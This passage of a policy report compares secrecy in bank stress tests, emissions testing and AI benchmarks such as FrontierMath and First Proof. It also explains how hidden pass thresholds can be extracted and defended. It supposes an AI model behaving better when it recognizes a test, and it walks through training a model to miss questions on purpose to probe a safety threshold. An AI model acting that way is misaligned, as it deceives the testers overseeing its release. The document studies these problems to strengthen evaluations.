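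Barr cast the only vote against the final rules. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, his dissent from the proposals, Barr (2025) predicts a "one-way ratchet" in which banks object wherever a model overestimates their losses and keep quiet wherever it underestimates them, so each round of comments may weaken the test. He found signs of this before any comments had arrived. If the Fed had used its new credit, market and operational risk models in 2024 or 2025, the banks' projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, equivalent to roughly $115 billion of capital.

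The Fed answers that changes to its revenue model largely offset this effect. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the revenue model uses the banks' own estimates of some income and expenses, and banks have a reason to make those estimates optimistic. He also objects that the Fed did not try to quantify the effect of gaming, although it admits that disclosure makes gaming easier. Without such an estimate, the Fed's conclusion that the benefits justify the costs is mostly a matter of judgement. Nobody seems to have measured how much gaming secrecy prevented either, so the opposing view has the same weakness.

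Barr was right about delay, at least in the short run. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented from the decision to freeze the buffers, saying it left banks with requirements based on outdated information. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's current head of supervision, replied that waiting would let the Fed correct its models first. A year's delay may be reasonable when an agency publishes 21 models for the first time, but a delay at every major revision would be much more worrying.

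Barr proposed instead that the Fed keep the models secret but stop using the results to set binding requirements. Most banks would have a fixed 2.5% buffer, those with large trading businesses would have a higher one, and the Fed could impose individual requirements in exceptional cases. He argued that this would remove the legal reason for publishing the models. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, called the idea poor policy and inconsistent with the law, according to Banking Dive. The proposal would make secrecy easier to defend, but fixed buffers would reflect each bank's risks less closely.

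### Volkswagen and the published emissions test

Volkswagen gamed a published test in a different way, by installing software in its diesel cars that detected the official laboratory test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and the US Environmental Protection Agency later announced the existence of the software in September 2015.

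A bank games the stress test by changing which assets it holds, and supervisors can see the change in its accounts. Volkswagen's cars, by contrast, lowered their emissions only during tests. Keeping the emissions limit secret would not have helped, because the software only had to detect the test. Unannounced measurements on real roads would have exposed the cheating even with a published limit. An AI model that behaves better when it recognizes a test presents the same problem, so testers should worry more about disguising the test than about hiding the threshold.

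### Which conditions apply to AI

The Fed's argument for secrecy depends on a regulator hiding its models from the companies it judges, so it could apply to the NSA's classified test, but not to a threshold an AI developer sets for itself.

Banks and AI developers both have strong reasons to game a test. A slightly better result could save the bank in the earlier example $5 billion in capital, and it might let an AI developer release a model months earlier. The developer can also make changes faster, since it can retrain a model to refuse certain questions within days, while a large bank needs longer to rebuild its loan book.

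Repeated verdicts gradually reveal a secret threshold. Large banks take the Fed's test only once a year, which slows this down, but the NSA's test has no such limit. Capping attempts per model would keep the threshold secret for longer.

The Fed can change its models from year to year, which helps it respond to gaming. An AI tester needs to change its questions more often, because developers release new frontier models every few months. If the tester took public comments on every new set of questions, developers would have read the questions before they were used, and the questions would be out of date. The tester could instead publish its scoring method, pass mark and rules on repeated attempts for comment, and write new secret questions for each round. This resembles the policy that worked best in the lending example, where the regulator revealed only what was hard to exploit.

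Delayed publication also depends on how much the test changes. Barr warns that the Fed can't "un-disclose" its models until they change materially. Similarly, an AI tester could safely publish last year's questions only if this year's were new. If it had merely reworded them, developers could train on the old set.

The banks could threaten to sue, which gave them leverage that few people have over AI criteria. They could sue because the Fed is a public agency and its test had binding consequences. The NSA is also a public agency, but its framework is formally voluntary, so a developer that objected to the threshold would probably have a weaker case. Governments therefore have some incentive to call an influential secret test voluntary. A legislature could remove that incentive by requiring written reasons for any official AI threshold that affects a release, whether or not the threshold is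 legally binding.

A right to comment will mostly help those who can afford to use it. In the Fed's case, the banks had lawyers, economists and billions of dollars at stake, while the people a banking crisis would hurt had no comparable organization. AI developers would have a similar advantage. As one safeguard, whenever the tester changes its criteria, it could apply the old and new versions to the same set of earlier models and publish how many verdicts differ. If each revision let more models pass, outsiders could see that the criteria were getting looser without seeing the test questions.

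## Sealed answers in AI tests, from FrontierMath to First Proof

People who write mathematics tests for AI models hide the answers because a model trained on an answer can repeat it without solving the problem. FrontierMath, a large private test, relied on contracts for its secrecy, and its sponsor turned out to hold most of the answers. First Proof, which began in February 2026, posted its questions publicly with encrypted answers and released the answers eight days later. Even when a secret is well kept, developers learn something about it from every score or verdict.

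### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), the paper that launched the later test, describes FrontierMath as several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days. Each answer is a whole number or a formula, so a computer can grade it. Epoch published a few examples and kept the rest private.

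The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed agreements to keep them confidential. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of them believed only Epoch would use their work. But OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions.

Epoch AI could not reveal OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model, which set a record on the test. Epoch then named OpenAI as a supporter, but it did not explain who owned the problems or who could read them until January 2025, after contributors and others had raised concerns.

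Epoch pointed to two safeguards. The first, described in its reply in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train models on the material. The second was a holdout set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. But bruce warned in *bruce's shortform*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the holdout set did not exist yet. Epoch confirmed that it was still finalising the set.

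There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. The holdout set could expose a serious breach, but probably not a small one. Suppose a model scores 80% on the problems whose answers its developer holds. Even if it had not trained on those answers, its score on 50 equally hard problems would usually fall between about 69% and 91% by chance, so the holdout set could not reveal that training on the answers had inflated a score by five points. OpenAI was also going to receive the 50 holdout questions, so it could have paid mathematicians to solve them.

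The contracts protected the problems from the public much better than they protected the test from OpenAI, its sponsor. The mathematicians were bound by written agreements, but OpenAI had only promised verbally not to train on the problems. The contract also kept OpenAI's role secret, so contributors could not object before handing over their work. A cryptographic commitment would not have solved this, because it can show whether someone changed an answer but not who has read it. Epoch could have published the sponsor's name, a list of everyone with access and a written ban on training before asking for any problems.

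The private problems are now of little use for distinguishing the best models. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September. After an update, Epoch AI lists 338 problems, 12 of them public. The earlier version had 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch AI still notes that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the problems.

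Epoch has since helped to make a test that has no answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and four other models solved none. No sponsor can leak the answers to such a test, but the test can't distinguish between models that all fail, and each problem loses its value once somebody publishes a solution.

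### Ten questions and an eight-day secret

First Proof is a set of ten questions that came up in the research of eleven mathematicians, who had answered them but not published the answers. Each proof was about five pages or less. On February 5, 2026, the mathematicians published the questions, posted the answers online in encrypted form, and promised to release the answers on February 13. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that this revived a practice from the era of Gauss, when mathematicians posted encrypted proofs before revealing them.

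The encrypted files worked much like a commitment, but some encryption methods let a cheat prepare a file that opens to different texts with different keys. Organisers should therefore also publish an ordinary hash of the answers.

The delay had to be short because the questions were public and other experts could answer them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) estimated that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of them within a week. A correct proof released after a month or two would have been poor evidence that an AI system had found it. But a one-day delay would have left little time for long attempts. OpenAI ran a model that was still in training. It solved two problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued.

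Encrypting the answers did not ensure that the questions were new. The team had tested about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models, partly to find out whether answers already existed. They turned off the option that let the companies train on the conversations, though Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30. Despite this testing, three of the ten questions overlapped with earlier work. A sketch of the proof for the first question had been on its author's homepage, the ninth question was a variant of a theorem published in 2024, and the main idea in an AI system's answer to the tenth was already in an online paper.

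That answer was also better than the team's own. Tamara Kolda, who had set the question, found that the AI system's method needed less computation than hers and planned to borrow from it. A sealed answer shows what the people who set the test knew on a certain date, but it may not be the best answer.

### What the first entrants claimed

The two strongest entries came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems just as the answers came out, and its chief scientist said six were probably correct. Six days later, the company withdrew its claim about the second problem, citing the official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), written in November, puts OpenAI's total after expert review at about five. Most assessors accepted six solutions from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent.

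Together, the two companies at least partly solved up to eight of the ten problems, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Publicly available models solved two in the team's own trials, and outsiders who linked several models together added one more. Daniel Litt, a mathematician not involved in the project, said the models also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

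There was also disagreement about how much people had helped the models. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented. For some problems, the staff chose the best of several attempts. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the rules allowed no mathematical input from people. But the organisers enforced no rules and only asked participants to share complete transcripts. Google's team said that nobody had intervened in Aletheia's work, but outsiders could not verify that either.

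First Proof's encrypted answers did little to settle which submitted proofs were correct. A FrontierMath submission can be graded by checking whether its number matches the answer, but a correct proof in First Proof can look nothing like the author's, so someone has to read it and decide. The organisers had fixed the answers in advance but set no grading scheme, and they left the judging to informal online discussion. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, they found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check.

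### Later rounds

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four systems, each given the ten problems and 24 hours to answer without further help. The organisers accepted only publicly available models and turned down offers to test companies' internal ones. They therefore knew exactly what they were testing, but their results could not show what the strongest models could do.

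About 30 specialists graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Two or three read each proof and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as passes. When some referees asked where one category ended and the next began, the editors told them that a proof needed only minor revisions if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone checking the fix. The rule is sensible, but ideally the organisers would have written it down before grading began.

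The rules also let a proof pass despite poor citations, since the editors had said that any correct and comprehensible proof should get at least "minor revisions". Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, had published earlier. Two of them reused his labels without citing that paper. In the next round, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so readers could see this weakness in the results.

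The third round, in October, also discouraged guessing. Referees scored each proof from −1 to 1 and gave a blank answer 0. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system from Anthropic, left five problems blank and solved three of the other five.

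| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the AI systems | Entrants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Who judged the proofs | Anyone, in online discussion | About 30 referees | About 30 referees |
| From start of testing to release of answers | 8 days | 13 days | 12 days |
| Best single system | About 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Solved by at least one system | Up to 8 | 7 | 10 |

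The best system in June and October was ProofCouncil, which academics had built on several companies' models. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run in October, while GPT-6 Astra on its own cost $36 and solved seven problems. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), solved none. The next round is due in the first half of January 2027.

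First Proof has also taken unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it tests. Unlike Epoch in 2024, it disclosed the donations in its reports and explained how it would use the money. According to the timetable and records in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) and the earlier report, it released the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the systems' logs at the end of each of these rounds. A reader who suspects that a donor was treated leniently can check the proofs.

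### Publishing the best of many attempts

OpenAI disclosed that it had selected its best attempts, but developers on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, did not have to disclose such selection. The site ranks models by asking visitors to compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that it had let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. As mentioned earlier, Meta tested 27 private variants before Llama 4.

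In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests against the other model. The researchers also submitted variants to the real site and found that a company could gain from submitting several even when the models were identical. Some of the gain is therefore luck, and some may come from choosing a version that voters actually prefer.

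A generous limit on attempts would not help much. If the variants' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three will average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of 27 about 2.0. A cap of ten would still leave Meta more than three quarters of the advantage it could get from 27 attempts. Publishing every score, including those of variants the company never releases, would be better because readers could see how far the chosen variant stood above the others.

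The same bias affects reports that AI has solved famous problems. In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Tao said that "successes are announced and failures are not". If a company announces four solved problems, the public needs to know whether it tried five or 700. First Proof's organisers remove this uncertainty for their ten questions by publishing results for every problem and every system they test.

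### How results reveal a hidden threshold

In the earlier example of Google DeepMind's alert threshold, seven pass-or-fail answers were enough to find a whole-number value. With 1,000 possible values, it would take ten answers, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Suppose a model passes if it scores below a threshold of 61.3%, and the possible thresholds run from 0.1% to 100.0%. A developer submits a version that scores 50.0%, which passes, so the threshold must be higher. Versions at 75.0% and 62.5% fail, and one at 56.2% passes. After these four answers, only the 63 values from 56.3% to 62.5% remain, and six more answers will identify the threshold. The developer must be able to predict and adjust its model's score for this to work, for instance by training the model to miss some questions on purpose. A developer that submits only its ordinary models learns more slowly.

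Exact scores reveal more about the answers and can help someone who has never seen the questions. Suppose an entrant submits 200 sheets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. About half will score slightly above 50%, by an average of 1.3 points. If the entrant keeps only those sheets and answers each question by their majority vote, the combined sheet should score about 60%. The gain reflects no knowledge of the subject, and the same sheet would score about 50% on new questions.

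Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt analysed this kind of attack in 2015 and proposed a defence called the Ladder. The leaderboard shows an entrant a new, rounded score only if it beats that entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise keeps showing the old one. If the margin were five points and the first sheet scored 50%, a random sheet would have to score over 55% to change the display, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 1,000. The entrant would usually learn nothing from the other 199 sheets and couldn't tell which ones to keep.

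Blum and Hardt proved that, for n questions and k submissions, the error in the Ladder's best displayed score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^⅓. This bound rises very slowly with more submissions, but it also falls slowly with more questions. If the unknown constant is about 1, 1,000 questions and 200 submissions give a bound of 23 percentage points. The error may be much smaller in practice, but the bound is almost useless for a test with only ten problems. The Ladder also hides real improvements smaller than the margin.

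Cynthia Dwork, Hardt and colleagues published a related method, the reusable holdout, in the same year. It suits a tester who can give developers a practice set similar to the secret one. When a developer asks for a result, the tester compares the results on the two sets. If they roughly agree, the tester reports the practice result, which the developer could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, the tester reports the secret result with random noise added and counts it towards a fixed limit on such answers. The tester also adds a little noise to the comparison, so the developer can't find the exact threshold.

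Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on invented data in which nothing could predict the labels, so every method's true accuracy was 50%. When they reused an ordinary holdout set to choose variables, the resulting classifier appeared to be more than 60% accurate, while the reusable holdout correctly showed about 50%. For tests of dangerous knowledge, the practice set is a problem because realistic questions could themselves be hazardous.

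A developer can average noise away over many reports. If each reported score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the average of 100 reports has a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Noise also shouldn't let a dangerous model pass, so a safety tester could instead make the limit stricter by a random amount. If the true limit were 60%, the tester would draw a new limit between 55% and 60% for each test, and a model that scores 61% would never pass. A developer could eventually find the true limit from many results, but it would need more attempts than before, and some acceptable models would fail.

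Limiting attempts is simpler. Three pass-or-fail results can narrow 1,000 possible thresholds to 125 at best, which leaves a range of 12.5 points. The tester should apply the limit to each developer, since a limit per model would let a developer submit small variants as new models. Developers could still share what they learn with each other, so the tester may also need to change the threshold occasionally.

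Using fresh questions, as each round of First Proof does, makes memorised answers useless, but it doesn't hide a threshold that stays the same from one set to the next. Each round also takes months to prepare, and the last two needed about 30 specialists to grade only ten problems.

### When to open the answers

Answers should stay secret until every entrant has submitted its work. After that, secrecy mainly keeps mistakes from being found. OpenAI corrected its claim about the second problem within a week because the official answers and comments were public. In the later rounds, First Proof published its answers a few days after grading, so anyone could challenge a verdict while the tested systems were still current.

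A test can no longer serve as a secret one once its answers are released. *Continual Graph Memory* reports running its own system on the October problems after the solutions had come out. The system was kept offline, and a second language model compared its final statements with the published answers, but the proofs were not reviewed. This is a reasonable way to develop a system, but the result is weaker evidence than one from before the release.

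FrontierMath has no date for disclosing its private problems, which leaves outsiders able to inspect only 12 of 338. Epoch has a good reason to keep some problems private, since weaker or cheaper models may still find them hard. But if 17 of the 338 had errors, a random sample of 12 would have slightly less than an even chance of including one, while a random sample of 60 would have a 97% chance. Epoch could publish 60 and still have 278 for private testing, though it would need OpenAI's permission for those that OpenAI owns.

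For a safety test, the deadline should depend on the decision the result supports. An error in a mathematics ranking is embarrassing whenever it is found, but an error in a virology test matters most while people are using the model, when the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw it. If models stay current for about five months, a review that begins after six months can do little about the model that was tested. Outside experts should therefore see the questions, answers and scoring notes within weeks of the verdict, even if the public has to wait longer for the dangerous parts.
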